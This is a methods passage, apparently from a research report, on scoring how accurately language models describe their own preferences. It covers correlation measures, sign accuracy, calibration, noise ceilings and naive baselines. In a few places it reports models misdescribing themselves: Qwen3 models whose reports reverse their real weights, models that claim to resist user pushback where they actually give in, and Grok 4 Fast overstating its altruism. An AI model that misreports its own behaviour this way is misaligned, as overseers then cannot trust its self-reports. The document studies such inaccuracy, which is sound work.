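Spearman correlation exceeds Pearson correlation when a report has the right order but distorts the sizes. *Raiders of the Lost Correlation* gives the example of the numbers 1 to 10 and their tenth powers, which are in the same order and so have a Spearman correlation of 1, but a Pearson correlation of only .70. Similarly, the report of 100, 10, −5, −10 and 0 in the earlier table ranks all five attributes correctly but makes distance look like almost the only one that matters, when the model also has a strong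 preference against noise.

Outliers can also make the Pearson and Spearman correlations differ. Saccenti shows that one distant point can pull a Pearson correlation from near 0 towards 1 while hardly changing the Spearman correlation. This is less of a danger for weights between −100 and 100. The fixed range also limits the effect of a curved relation. If a model reported the cube of each weight, rescaled to the same range, the pooled Pearson correlation for uniformly drawn weights would still be .92.

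Pearson correlation is higher than Spearman when a report gets the large weights right but mixes up the small ones. The report of 90, 0, 10, −80 and 5 scores .89 on Pearson and .60 on Spearman, yet it would predict about 85% of the model's choices. Rank correlation penalizes a swap between two minor attributes as much as a swap between two major ones, which is usually too severe when the goal is to predict choices.

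Ties also complicate rank scores. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which 24 language models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the order implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. When models were allowed to answer that two values were equal or that it depended, the researchers excluded those answers because ties would have spoiled the rankings. Allowing neutral answers only in the direct questions raised the Spearman correlation for one large Llama model from about .2 to about .7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered many models' correlations to zero or below, since few definite choices remained. Reported weights could have a milder version of this problem, because a model that favours round numbers will often give two attributes the same weight.

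The choice of correlation also changes a conclusion in Mahajan and colleagues' study. They correlated this agreement between stated and revealed values with a general index of capability across 16 models. When only the direct questions allowed neutral answers, the Spearman correlation was .58 (p = .02) and the Pearson correlation was .42 (p = .11), so only the Spearman correlation was significant at the usual .05 threshold. A curved relation or one or two unusual models could produce this difference, and telling which would require a plot of the 16 points.

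A small gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations needs no explanation, since two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of .54 have a Spearman correlation of about .52. If Spearman were well above Pearson in a preference experiment, the model would probably represent the order of its weights accurately but convert them badly into numbers. If Pearson were well above Spearman, the model might be unable to distinguish its minor preferences, or the regression might have estimated them too roughly to rank. Refitting the learned weights on a fresh set of choices would help separate these two explanations. If the minor attributes change order between fits, the regression estimates are at least partly responsible.

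## Sign accuracy, size of error and calibration

A reported weight has a direction, given by its sign, and a size, and a model could report one accurately but not the other. If it reported the size of every weight correctly but left out all the minus signs, its pooled correlation over many random weights would average zero, the same as if its reports were unrelated to the true weights. Scoring direction and size separately would distinguish these two cases.

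### Scoring the direction

*Sign accuracy* is the share of attributes for which the reported and learned weights have the same sign. In the five-attribute example, the report has the wrong sign only for the age of the property, where the reported weight is −5 and the learned weight is 10, so its sign accuracy is 80%.

Random target weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so guessing the signs or always reporting a positive number gets about 50% right. Over 500 weights, a guesser would usually score between 46% and 54%. A single agent's score is much less informative because it covers only five weights. Out of 100 agents, a guesser would get at least four signs right for about 19, and all five right for about three.

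The chance level is higher when most of the learned weights have the same sign. If 60% of them are positive, a model that always reports positive numbers scores 60%. *Cohen's kappa*, one of the measures of agreement that Hutson and Yu (2021) review in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. In the example, observed agreement is 80%, and 60% of the learned weights and 40% of the reported ones are positive. Chance agreement is therefore .6 × .4 + .4 × .6 = .48, and kappa is (.80 − .48) / (1 − .48) = .62. The correction matters most for preferences that nobody instilled, because a model can guess many of their signs from common sense.

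Sign accuracy well below 50% would also be informative. Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well after training, but their report accuracy was clearly negative. Sign accuracy would help show whether these models reverse most directions or only those of the attributes with the largest weights. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar reversal in ordinary behaviour, with some models consistently rating themselves as good at resisting a user's pushback on the subjects where they gave in. When the researchers used other data to decide whether to reverse the answers, the correlation for one form of the question rose from .23 to .35. The same correction slightly lowered the average score of most methods, because most answers were already in the right direction.

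Scorers also need a rule for a reported weight of exactly 0, which has no sign. Giving it half credit keeps the chance level at 50%. Averaging several answers can produce a sign that most of them don't have. For example, six answers of 40 and four of −90 average −12. Scoring the sign of each answer before averaging would show how often this happens.

### When the weight is close to zero

In the example, reporting −5 instead of 10 for the age of the property lowers the sign score by a fifth. Reporting −90 instead of −60 doesn't affect the sign score, though the error is twice as large. The age of the property hardly affects the model's choices, so getting its direction wrong would rarely mislead anyone.

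The sign of the learned weight may also be wrong. Suppose the regression estimates each weight with a typical error of 15 points. A true weight of 10 would then be estimated as negative about a quarter of the time. For uniformly drawn weights, about 6% of the signs in the answer key would be wrong, so a perfect report would score about 94%.

One remedy is to exclude attributes whose learned weights are close to zero. In this illustration, excluding those between −20 and 20 removes about a fifth of the attributes, and fewer than 1% of the remaining signs are wrong. Researchers should apply the threshold to the learned weights, not the reported ones, and either choose it before seeing the scores or show the result for several thresholds.

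Another remedy is to count each attribute in proportion to its learned weight:

weighted sign accuracy = (sum of |Lᵢ| over correctly signed attributes) / (sum of |Lᵢ| over all attributes).

In the example, this is 200/210, or 95%. Random guessing still scores 50% on average, and no attribute has to be dropped. Weighting is usually better for predicting choices, because a sign error counts according to how much the attribute affects those choices.

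*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for testing explanations of machine-learning models, handles small weights in a third way. Its *sign agreement* is the share of the explanation's K most important features that are also in the true model's top K and have the same sign there. With K = 3, the example scores 1, since distance, noise and room size are the top three in both lists and all have the right sign. With K = 2, it scores only .5, because the report puts room size in the top two instead of distance, even though it has the right sign for both. *Signed rank agreement* also requires each feature to have the same rank in both lists, and with K = 3 the example scores 0. These measures avoid the problem of near-zero weights, but their scores depend on knowing the sizes of the weights as well as their directions.

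### How much correlation comes from direction alone

Suppose a model's reports carry some information about the signs of its learned weights L but none about their sizes. The model reports either 50 or −50 for each weight, and the sign is correct with probability p, whatever the weight's size. Suppose too that the learned weights are uniformly distributed between −100 and 100.

Multiplying L by the reported weight R gives 50|L| when the sign is right and −50|L| when it is wrong. The average of |L| is 50, so the average product is 50 × 50 × (2p − 1). L and R both average zero, which makes this their covariance. The standard deviation of L is 100/√3, or 57.7, and that of R is 50. Dividing the covariance by both gives

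r = 50(2p − 1) / 57.7 = .866(2p − 1).

A model that got every sign right would therefore score .87 without distinguishing a weight of 5 from one of 95. Using signs alone, a model would match GPT-4o's published .54 by getting 81% of them right (2p − 1 = .62), and GPT-4o-mini's .50 by getting 79% right.

This example illustrates how much a correlation can leave out and is not a finding about either model. GPT-4o's reports are not limited to two values, and its learned weights are regression coefficients, which need not be uniformly distributed. If the weights followed a normal distribution, getting every sign right would give a correlation of .80, and a correlation of .54 would require 84% of the signs to be right. Rescaling each agent's weights so that the largest is 100, as Atkinson and colleagues do, would raise the correlation for perfect signs only slightly, to .88.

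Other kinds of report could produce the same correlations with quite different sign accuracy.

| Hypothetical report | Correct signs for r = .54 | Correct signs for r = .74 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only, equally accurate for large and small weights | 81% | 93% |
| The same, but with sizes drawn at random from 0 to 100 | 86% | 99% |
| Direction only, always right above some size and guessing below it | 69% | 81% |
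| The true weight plus random noise (both normal) | 68% | 77% |

A model that tracks both direction and size with some noise needs only 68% of its signs correct to reach .54, because its sign errors fall mostly on small weights. Weighted sign accuracy is more stable. Direction-only reports with uniform weights need a weighted sign accuracy of 81% to reach .54, whether or not the errors are concentrated on small weights.

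No published study appears to have reported sign accuracy, absolute error or calibration for models' reports of instilled preferences. Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. give correlations, and the review by Singh et al. restates the original results as correlations. Plunkett et al. have released their data, so others could calculate the missing scores.

Those scores would help to explain why training on correct reports raised GPT-4o's correlation from .54 to .74. The training examples contain signed weights, so they show the model how to use the minus sign, which the report prompt doesn't explain. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. A convention about minus signs would carry over to any new decision, so some of the improvement could come from a clearer understanding of the question instead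 of better self-knowledge. If the models also got better at reporting size, the convention alone could not explain the gain.

### Measuring knowledge of size

The simplest way to isolate size is to correlate the absolute values of the learned and reported weights. In the example, the learned sizes are 80, 40, 20, 60 and 10, and the reported sizes are 60, 70, 10, 90 and 5. Their correlation is .78, compared with .93 for the signed weights. A model that reported every size correctly but omitted every minus sign would score 1. One that reported the correct signs with random sizes would average 0, and the correlation would be undefined for one that always reported the same size.

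A high correlation between absolute values is harder to achieve than a high signed correlation. If a report consisted of the true weights plus random noise, both normally distributed, a signed correlation of .54 would imply a correlation of only .26 between absolute values. The .26 found for GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that its reports were much less precise about size than about direction. Reports that were equally imprecise about both would be expected to score roughly the same.

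Researchers can also restrict the comparison to attributes whose direction the model reported correctly, to test whether it also reports their sizes accurately. They should still use absolute values. With the signs left in, reports with correct directions but random sizes would correlate with the actual weights at .75, because positive weights would be paired with positive reports and negative with negative. For the four correctly signed attributes in the example, the correlation between absolute values is .64. Four points are far too few for a reliable estimate, so this measure needs pooled data from many agents. It also leaves out every attribute whose sign the model got wrong, so researchers should report it alongside sign accuracy.

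In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models how much each attribute influenced their choices, but not in which direction. They studied preferences that the models already had. Eight model settings chose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A logistic regression on earlier choices estimated how much each attribute contributed to a new choice. In a new context, the model then scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The researchers supplied the direction, according to which drug was rated better on that attribute.

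The attribute that the models scored highest was also the main driver in the regression 61% of the time. Asking them to name the most important attribute gave the same figure. Every pair involved a trade-off, so at most three of the four attributes could favour the drug that the regression predicted, and a guess among those would be right at least a third of the time. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border. Their answers clearly contained some information about relative importance, but picking the top attribute is easier than stating how much each one matters.

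### How far off the numbers are

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between reported and learned weights. The errors in the example are 20, 30, 10, 30 and 15 points, which average 21. *Signed bias* is the average of R − L, which keeps the direction of each error. It is −5 here, so the reports are slightly too low on average.

An absolute error is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the weights are uniformly distributed between −100 and 100, reporting 0 for every weight gives an average error of 50 points, and so does reporting 100 or −100 with every sign correct. Replacing 100 and −100 with 50 and −50 halves the error to 25, though the answers contain no more information about the weights. The error can also be small because many of the weights are close to zero, as in the human data.

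One report can correlate better with behaviour than another and still have a larger average error. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, when the models saw only a description of the situation, their answers about AI agents in general correlated better with their behaviour (.16) than their answers about themselves did (.04). But the general answers had a slightly larger average error, .27 against .25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers about themselves understated the models' actual rates by .19 on average, and the general answers understated them by .07. Answers close to zero can have a fairly small error when the behaviour is rare, even if they are no higher where it is more common.

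Signed bias is easy to interpret for such rates. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) applies a similar measure, the *calibration gap*, to altruism and proposes counting a gap of up to 5 percentage points as well calibrated. Grok 4 Fast behaved altruistically in 56% of cases and overstated its rate by 33 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved altruistically in 85% and understated its rate by 5 points. A gap of zero does not guarantee accurate reports, since overstatement in some situations can cancel understatement in others.

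This cancelling is almost certain with preference weights. A model that exaggerates everything reports positive weights that are too high and negative weights that are too low, so its signed bias may be zero. Averaging |R| − |L| would detect the exaggeration. In the example, the reported sizes average 47 and the learned sizes average 42, a difference of 5 points.

*Calibration slope* and *intercept* come from fitting a line that predicts the learned weight from the reported one:

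L = intercept + slope × R.

Ideally the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so that attributes reported at 60 have learned weights that average 60. A slope below 1 means the reports are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to zero. The example has a slope of .78 and an intercept of 6.1. Some researchers instead predict reports from learned weights, which generally gives a different slope.

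*Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, a comparison of two medical analysis programs, points out that there can be a lot of scatter even when the slope is 1. Pearson correlation does detect scatter, but not a wrong scale or offset.

*Lin's concordance coefficient* combines both requirements. In terms of learned and reported weights, the formula that Hutson and Yu give is

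ρc = 2s_LR / (s_L² + s_R² + (L̄ − R̄)²),

where s_LR is the covariance of the two lists, s_L² and s_R² are their variances, and L̄ and R̄ are their averages. It equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is 1 only when the two lists have the same average and the same spread. For the example, ρc = 5,160 / (2,320 + 3,320 + 25) = .91.

Suppose the model divides every reported weight by four, giving 15, 17.5, −2.5, −22.5 and −1.25. The last column of the table shows the result for each report when researchers rescale both the learned and the reported weights so that the largest in magnitude in each list is 100 or −100.

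| Measure | Original report | Divided by four | Either report, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | .93 | .93 | .93 |
| Spearman correlation | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Sign accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 21 | 30.75 | 23.6 |
| Signed bias | −5 | −8.75 | −6.9 |
| Calibration slope | .78 | 3.11 | .87 |
| Calibration intercept | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Concordance | .91 | .50 | .92 |

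Dividing by four leaves both correlations and all the signs unchanged. But the average error rises by almost half, and concordance falls from .91 to .50.

Improving the calibration slope can also lower concordance. A model that is unsure of its weights can reduce its squared error by reporting less extreme numbers. Suppose its reports correlate with the learned weights at .54 and both lists average zero. If the reports have the same spread as the learned weights, concordance and the slope are both .54. If the model multiplies every report by .54, the slope rises to 1 and the average squared error falls by 23%, but concordance drops to .45 because the reports are now less spread out than the learned weights. Researchers should therefore decide whether they want lower squared error or a matching spread before training a model to improve its score.

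Concordance is also unreliable for a single agent, which has only five pairs of values. Even with ten pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, a standard test in simulations by Hutson and Yu wrongly found agreement 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Putting both lists on the same scale

All these measures of error assume that a weight of 40 means the same thing in the reported and learned lists. Choices do not reveal the overall size of the weights, so the researchers' method sets the scale of the learned weights, and the report prompt defines 100 only as the end of the scale. One model might use 100 for the attribute that matters most in this decision, while another saves it for the strongest preference imaginable. If every reported weight is a quarter of the learned one, the gap may therefore reflect only a different use of the scale rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

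Atkinson and colleagues rescale the target and learned weights but do not describe rescaling the reports. This doesn't affect their correlations, but it would matter for absolute error. A fair comparison applies the same rescaling rule to each agent's learned and reported weights. The original report and the one divided by four then have the same error, 23.6. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 21, because rescaling made every learned weight 25% larger.

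*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly normalised human participants' ratings of how important each feature was and the features' estimated influence on their responses before measuring the distance between the two. Dividing signed preference weights by the largest absolute value in each list preserves zero and every sign. Subtracting each list's average would move the zero point, and fitting a separate slope and intercept for every agent could make a completely reversed report score as perfect.

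Dividing by the largest weight means that an error in one number changes all the others. Researchers could instead divide each list by the square root of the sum of its squares. The squared distance between the two lists is then 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so squared error adds no information beyond the cosine. Removing the scale completely makes the comparison fair but also removes most of what an error in points could add.

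To test the absolute size of reported weights, researchers would need to define the scale in the question. They could ask the model to give its most important attribute 100 or −100 and rate the others relative to it, then rescale the learned weights in the same way. If the largest number in a report was 25, the model would have failed to follow the instructions. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on correct reports had seen examples of the intended range, so absolute errors would mean more for them than for the same models before that training.

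Sometimes no shared scale is possible. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) expressed the link between ratings and probe readings in standard deviations because the readings have no natural unit. It could still compare the directions in which they changed. Over ten turns of conversation, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe readings fell.

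### Confidence is a different number

In research on language models, calibration also commonly refers to a model's confidence, which is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers often summarise this with *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) used this measure to compare ways of estimating whether a model had marked students' answers correctly. The model's own stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in all six combinations of dataset and model size.

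A reported weight of 80 is an estimate of how much an attribute matters, not 80% confidence. A model could be very sure that a weight is 5. A model can also be well calibrated in one of these senses but not the other. If it guessed every sign and gave 50% confidence each time, its confidence would be well calibrated but its reports would be useless. Plunkett and colleagues treat the two subjects separately for a related reason. Good confidence judgments show that a model can tell whether its answers are correct, but it might infer this from the answers themselves without knowing how it produced them.

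A model's confidence can still contain information that its answer lacks. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) intervened in a model's computation on some trials and asked the model whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered no in every scorable report, 94 after real interventions and 96 after sham ones, so its answers alone showed no detection. But its average confidence was .62 after real interventions and .86 after sham ones.

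A preference experiment could test for something similar by asking the model how likely the sign of each reported weight is to be correct, right after it reports that weight. If signs given with 90% confidence were right far more often than those given with 60%, users would know which parts of a report to rely on, even if the overall correlation stayed at .54.

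## How high a score could be

GPT-4o's report accuracy is a correlation of .54, and some of the gap between that and a perfect 1 comes from the measurements rather than the model's reports. A perfect score is the right standard for how closely the reports match the estimated weights, regardless of why they differ, but it is too strict for judging self-knowledge because the learned weights are themselves estimates. Researchers can set other ceilings by asking how much of the gap noise could explain, what a model would score by reciting the rule it was trained on, how accurate its reports become with practice, or how well people do.

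### The limit set by noise

The *reliability* of a measurement is the correlation to expect between two independent rounds of it. If researchers collected another 50 choices per agent from the same model and fitted the regression again, a reliability of .90 would mean that the old and new learned weights correlated at .90. Noise in either the learned or the reported weights lowers the correlation between them, and the standard correction reverses this:

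corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of learned weights × reliability of reported weights).

Neither language-model study gives its own reliabilities, so suppose they are .90 for the learned weights and .95 for the reported ones. The square root of their product is .925, and dividing the observed correlation of .54 by this gives a corrected correlation of .58. If the underlying weights agreed perfectly, the observed correlation would be about .925.

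Correcting for both kinds of noise estimates how well the model's typical answer would match its weights if researchers had unlimited choices and reports. But noise in the reports is a defect for anyone who relies on them, so a score for the reports as given should correct only for noise in the learned weights. In the example, this gives .54 / √.90 = .57, and the matching ceiling is √.90, or .95.

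Researchers can estimate reliability from data they already have by splitting it in half. They randomly divide each agent's 50 choices into two sets of 25, fit a regression to each set, and correlate the two sets of weights across all the agents. This correlation, h, underestimates the reliability of the full set because each half has only 25 choices. The usual adjustment is 2h / (1 + h), so halves that correlate at .82 imply a reliability of .90 for all 50 choices. For the reports, researchers would average five of the ten answers, average the other five, and correlate the two averages. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

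Splitting works less well for Atkinson and colleagues, whose 16 decisions per agent would leave eight in each half to estimate five coefficients. A second full set of decisions would be better, and it is easy to collect because a model doesn't get tired or bored. The second set must use new pairs of options, because at temperature 0 a model normally gives the same answer to the same prompt. Repeating the old questions would therefore make even a poor measurement look perfectly reliable.

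### What counts as noise

The correction depends heavily on what researchers treat as noise, as a study of people shows. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had 239 people choose among three homes 14 times and then say what percentage of their decision had rested on each of six attributes. One or two days later, the same people repeated the task with different homes. For each attribute, the researchers correlated people's weights across the two sessions. These correlations averaged .47 for weights estimated from choices and .76 for stated weights. In the first session, estimated and stated weights correlated at .54, the same as GPT-4o's figure.

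Entering .47 and .76 into the formula raises that .54 to .90, which would mean that people know their own weights almost perfectly. But some of the change between sessions may have been real. If someone cared more about commuting on the second day, the first day's estimate was not wrong.

To separate the two causes, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people whose second-day choices exactly followed their first-day preferences. Weights estimated from the simulated choices correlated at .75 with the first-day weights. Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that much of the gap between .47 and .75 came from people applying their preferences inconsistently. But the .75 is a correlation between a noisy estimate and the exact preferences that produced it, while the .47 is between two noisy estimates. Two noisy estimates of the same preferences should correlate at about .75², or .56, so inconsistency explains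 much less of the low reliability. Using .56 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation of .83, while using .75 would give .72.

A fine-tuned model has an advantage here because its parameters stay the same between sessions. Its effective weights could still depend on the options it sees, for example if it ignores hotel noise below a certain level. Two sets of hotels would then give different weights, and the correction would treat the difference as measurement error, although it would be a stable feature of how the model chooses.

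### Simulating the noise

Blandfort and Pawar estimated noise ceilings by *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates repeat measurements. They were predicting rates, such as how often a model abandons correct answers in each of 23 academic subjects, and they measured each rate on a limited number of trials. To see how much the rates would vary by chance, they treated each measured rate as the true probability and simulated new trials from it. If a model abandoned correct answers on 6 of 20 questions, it had a 30% chance of doing so in each simulated trial. They generated 300 pairs of simulated data sets for every combination of model and evaluation, estimated reliability from the correlations between paired sets, and used the square root of the reliability as the ceiling. A reliability of .81, for example, gives a ceiling of .90.

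The researchers dropped a combination if its reliability was below .5, if the model behaved the same way in every condition, or if fewer than three conditions were usable. This removed 15 of 108 combinations. In nine, the model never showed the behaviour, so there was no variation to predict, and in the other six the rates were too noisy. The rule used only the measured behaviour, so it could not favour one prediction method over another. An earlier version of the rule used the lower end of the ceiling's confidence interval and wrongly discarded combinations with high ceilings but few conditions.

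The correction made little difference to the main result. Models that saw the exact test questions had an average correlation of .24, and their median score as a share of the ceiling was .27, so noisy measurement does not explain why the predictions were weak.

A bootstrap of this kind can set the ceiling too high, because measured rates already contain noise, which makes them more spread out than the true rates. If noise and real differences contribute equally to the spread, the true reliability is .50, but a bootstrap that simulates as many trials as in the original data would estimate it as .67.

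For learned weights, the same method could err badly in the other direction, making the weights look much less reliable than they are. Researchers would treat the fitted regression as the true model and use its probabilities to simulate choices. But the penalty on large coefficients keeps those probabilities away from 0 and 1. By a rough calculation, if the real model made 50 perfectly consistent choices, the simulated model would still pick the option with the lower total about 30% of the time, although the real model never did.

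It is better to simulate a model that always picks the option with the higher total, then fit its choices in the usual way. By a similar rough calculation, the weights estimated from 50 such choices would correlate at about .97 with the true weights. Plunkett and colleagues' noise ceiling could not have been much higher than that, since any departure from a consistent linear rule would lower it.

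### Why decision fit is a different ceiling

Report accuracy can exceed decision fit, which is the correlation between a model's learned weights and the target weights. GPT-4o's decision fit is .84, but its reports could score higher than that. The limit would be .84 if the model had worked out the target weights from its training examples and recited them, because the score would then be the correlation between the target weights and the learned weights.

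A model that describes its own choices has no such limit. The model in the earlier example kept some of its original preference for space and quiet. Its decision fit was only .47, but a report of the learned weights would have scored 1.

Decision fit still gives a lower bound on the noise ceiling. The target weights are exact, so noise in the estimated learned weights can only lower their correlation with the targets, provided the estimation errors are unrelated to the targets. GPT-4o's decision fit was .84, so its noise ceiling must lie between .84 and about .97. Correcting for noise in the learned weights therefore raises GPT-4o's report accuracy from .54 to between .56 and .64. For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected figure is between .52 and .57. The noise thus accounts for at most about .10 of GPT-4o's .46 shortfall from a perfect score.

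The next table shows the expected scores of two ideal reporters with GPT-4o's decision fit, leaving aside the small effect of the unknown scale.

| What the model reports | Scored against learned weights | Scored against target weights |
|---|---|---|
| The target weights, recited perfectly | .84 | 1 |
| The weights it really uses, described perfectly | .84 to .97 | .87 to 1 |

The ranges depend on why decision fit fell short of 1. If noise in the estimates was the only cause, the model had learned the target weights exactly, and the two reports would be identical. They would differ if there was very little noise, because the model had then learned something different from the target.

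A score reliably above decision fit would rule out pure recitation, but all the scores that Plunkett and colleagues published are below it, and so are compatible with either kind of report. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the reports predict where the learned weights depart from the targets. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because common sense might predict those departures.

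### What training on correct reports achieved

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the two preference-trained models again, this time on report prompts, to test whether this would make their reports more accurate. Each training example paired a prompt, such as the one asking how heavily the model weighted the features of a condo for Macbeth, with the five target weights for that agent.

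The training set had one example for each of the first 50 agents. The researchers then asked the model for reports on the other 50, whose weights it had learned from choices but had never seen stated. They repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped and averaged the results, so every agent served once as a test case. The extra training made only 150 updates to a model's parameters, from three passes through 50 examples, one at a time, compared with 1,500 in the original preference training.

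| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Report accuracy before report training | .54 | .50 |
| Report accuracy after report training | .74 | .75 |
| 95% interval after report training | .68 to .80 | .69 to .81 |
| Decision fit | .84 | .87 |
| Accuracy after training, divided by decision fit | 88% | 86% |

The 95% interval for the overall improvement was .16 to .29, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Memorising the examples could not have produced it either, because the remaining agents' weights were drawn at random and could not be predicted from those of the first 50. The models must have learned something general about how to answer, which may include the convention about minus signs.

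Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar saw this when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Afterwards, the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before this training. Plunkett and colleagues describe estimating weights from choices before and after report training, which lets them check for such a shift.

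Before training, GPT-4o scored .54, which is 73% of its score after training, and GPT-4o-mini scored .50, which is 67%. If training mostly taught the models to express information they already had, they were initially reporting about 70% as well as they could. But training may instead have given them a new ability, in which case the trained score is a poor estimate of the highest score the untrained model could get. The experiment cannot show which happened.

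### Teaching with slightly wrong answers

The target weights in the training examples described the models' own choices slightly inaccurately. Plunkett and colleagues used them so that training would not reward a model just for leaning towards common sense, for instance by reporting a slightly more positive weight on a condo's size than the rule implied.

The drawback is that this training rewards a model for recovering the rule, not for detecting where it departs from the rule. A model that learned to recover the rule perfectly would report the target weights for the new agents too, and would score .84 or .87. Decision fit is therefore a natural limit for this training, and both models came fairly close to it.

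A model trained on imperfect examples may still exceed that limit. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain which features of an input had influenced their behaviour. The example explanations were fixed and came from earlier versions of the same model or from similar models of other families. The models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour described in the examples. This happened when the examples stayed sufficiently correlated with the model's current behaviour throughout training.

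The target weights probably meet that condition, with correlations of .84 and .87, although Guo and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation. A simple check would be to score the trained models' reports against both the target weights and the learned weights. If the reports correlated more strongly with the learned weights, even though those contain estimation error and the targets are exact, that would suggest the models had gone beyond what the examples taught.

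Whatever that check showed, .74 and .75 would still be demonstrated scores, not upper bounds. They come from 50 examples, OpenAI's default training settings and a single wording of the question, and more examples or better settings might raise them.

Atkinson and colleagues have already recorded a higher figure without any training on reports. One of their runs with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached a report accuracy of .83 with a decision fit of .92. This run is a favourable case because the team tried 15 combinations of training settings and selected one partly for its report accuracy. The two teams also average their reports and scores differently, so the difference between .83 and .74 doesn't cleanly compare the models. The run still shows that a report accuracy of .83 is attainable.

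### The human level

Plunkett and colleagues compared their trained models with the human figure of about .80 to see whether a model describes its choices as well as a person would. A model could score higher than that, since nothing about human self-knowledge prevents it from doing better. The human figure also depends on the choices people face and on the method of averaging. The trained models do at least as well as people when compared with the pooled results of Morris and colleagues.

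People and the GPT models made similar numbers of choices per attribute. People made 100 choices involving nine attributes, or about 11 per attribute, and the models made 50 involving five, or 10 per attribute. In simulations, the psychologists' fitting method recovered the weights of artificial decision-makers almost perfectly. The psychologists still regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds, for reasons that apply equally to the models, so correcting only the human or only the model figures for noise would bias the comparison.

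The tasks differ more, because people were describing familiar tastes and choices they had just made and could remember. The models had to report five arbitrary weights for each of 100 characters, with none of their earlier choices in context.

A closer test would give people the same task as the models. Participants could study 50 choices made by an invented character with random preferences, choose between new options on the character's behalf, and then state the weights they had used. Researchers could score people and models with the same regression and the same kind of average. People might still recall individual examples or deliberately work out the rule while studying the examples, so similar scores would not mean that people and models reached their answers in the same way.

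## Comparing with a model that never had the training

GPT-4o's report accuracy of .54 may come partly from common-sense guesses rather than knowledge of its new preferences. Such guesses would be partly right if the imperfect training left some ordinary tastes in place. The *naive-model baseline* measures how much they could contribute. Researchers give the same report prompts to the original model, which has had no preference training, and score its answers against the learned weights of the preference-trained model.

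Plunkett and colleagues did this for both of their models. The table gives correlations with the learned weights, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | .54 (.47 to .62) | .50 (.42 to .59) |
| Original model | .10 (.02 to .19) | −.01 (−.09 to .08) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two lists have in common. After preference training, GPT-4o's reports shared 29% of their variation with the learned weights, compared with 1% for the original model's reports. This comparison accounts for knowledge from GPT-4o's initial training text as well as common sense. If that text happened to say how much condo buyers care about ceiling height, the original model had that information too, and it did not help much.

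### GPT-4o's small positive score

The interval for GPT-4o excludes zero, so its correlation of .10 needs an explanation. Some ordinary tastes may have survived training, or the random target weights may partly match common sense by chance. With 500 random weights, the correlation between the targets and anyone's common sense has a standard deviation of about .045, so a value of .10 would be unusual but not extraordinary.

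Both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, so a lucky draw should have raised GPT-4o-mini's baseline too, provided the two original models have similar common sense. Its baseline was −.01, which is slight evidence that GPT-4o's original tastes survived training. But the gap between the two baselines is less than two standard errors. A better test would correlate the original GPT-4o's reports with the target weights to detect a lucky draw, and with the differences between learned and target weights to detect surviving tastes.

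Whatever its source, researchers can estimate how much the .10 contributes to the .54. A *partial correlation* removes from two lists whatever a straight-line prediction from a third list explains, then correlates what is left:

partial correlation = (r_RL − r_RN · r_LN) / √((1 − r_RN²)(1 − r_LN²)),

where R stands for the preference-trained model's reports, L for its learned weights and N for the naive model's reports. For GPT-4o, r_RL is .54 and r_LN is .10. Plunkett and colleagues do not give r_RN, the correlation between the reports before and after preference training, so the table tries three values.

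| Correlation between old and new reports | Partial correlation | Naive prediction removed from learned weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .54 | .54 |
| .5 | .57 | .49 |
| .8 | .77 | .46 |

The partial correlation rises because it also removes the naive prediction from the reports. If the new reports relied heavily on common sense that the learned weights hardly reflect, removing it would correct many of their errors and make the model look more accurate than it was. To judge the reports as the model gave them, researchers should remove the naive prediction from the learned weights only, by leaving (1 − r_RN²) out of the formula. The three correlations are only compatible if r_RN is at most .89, and at that value the result is .45. Even with r_LN at .19, the top of its interval, the lowest possible result is .37. Common sense, as measured by the naive reports, therefore explains only a minor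 part of GPT-4o's accuracy.

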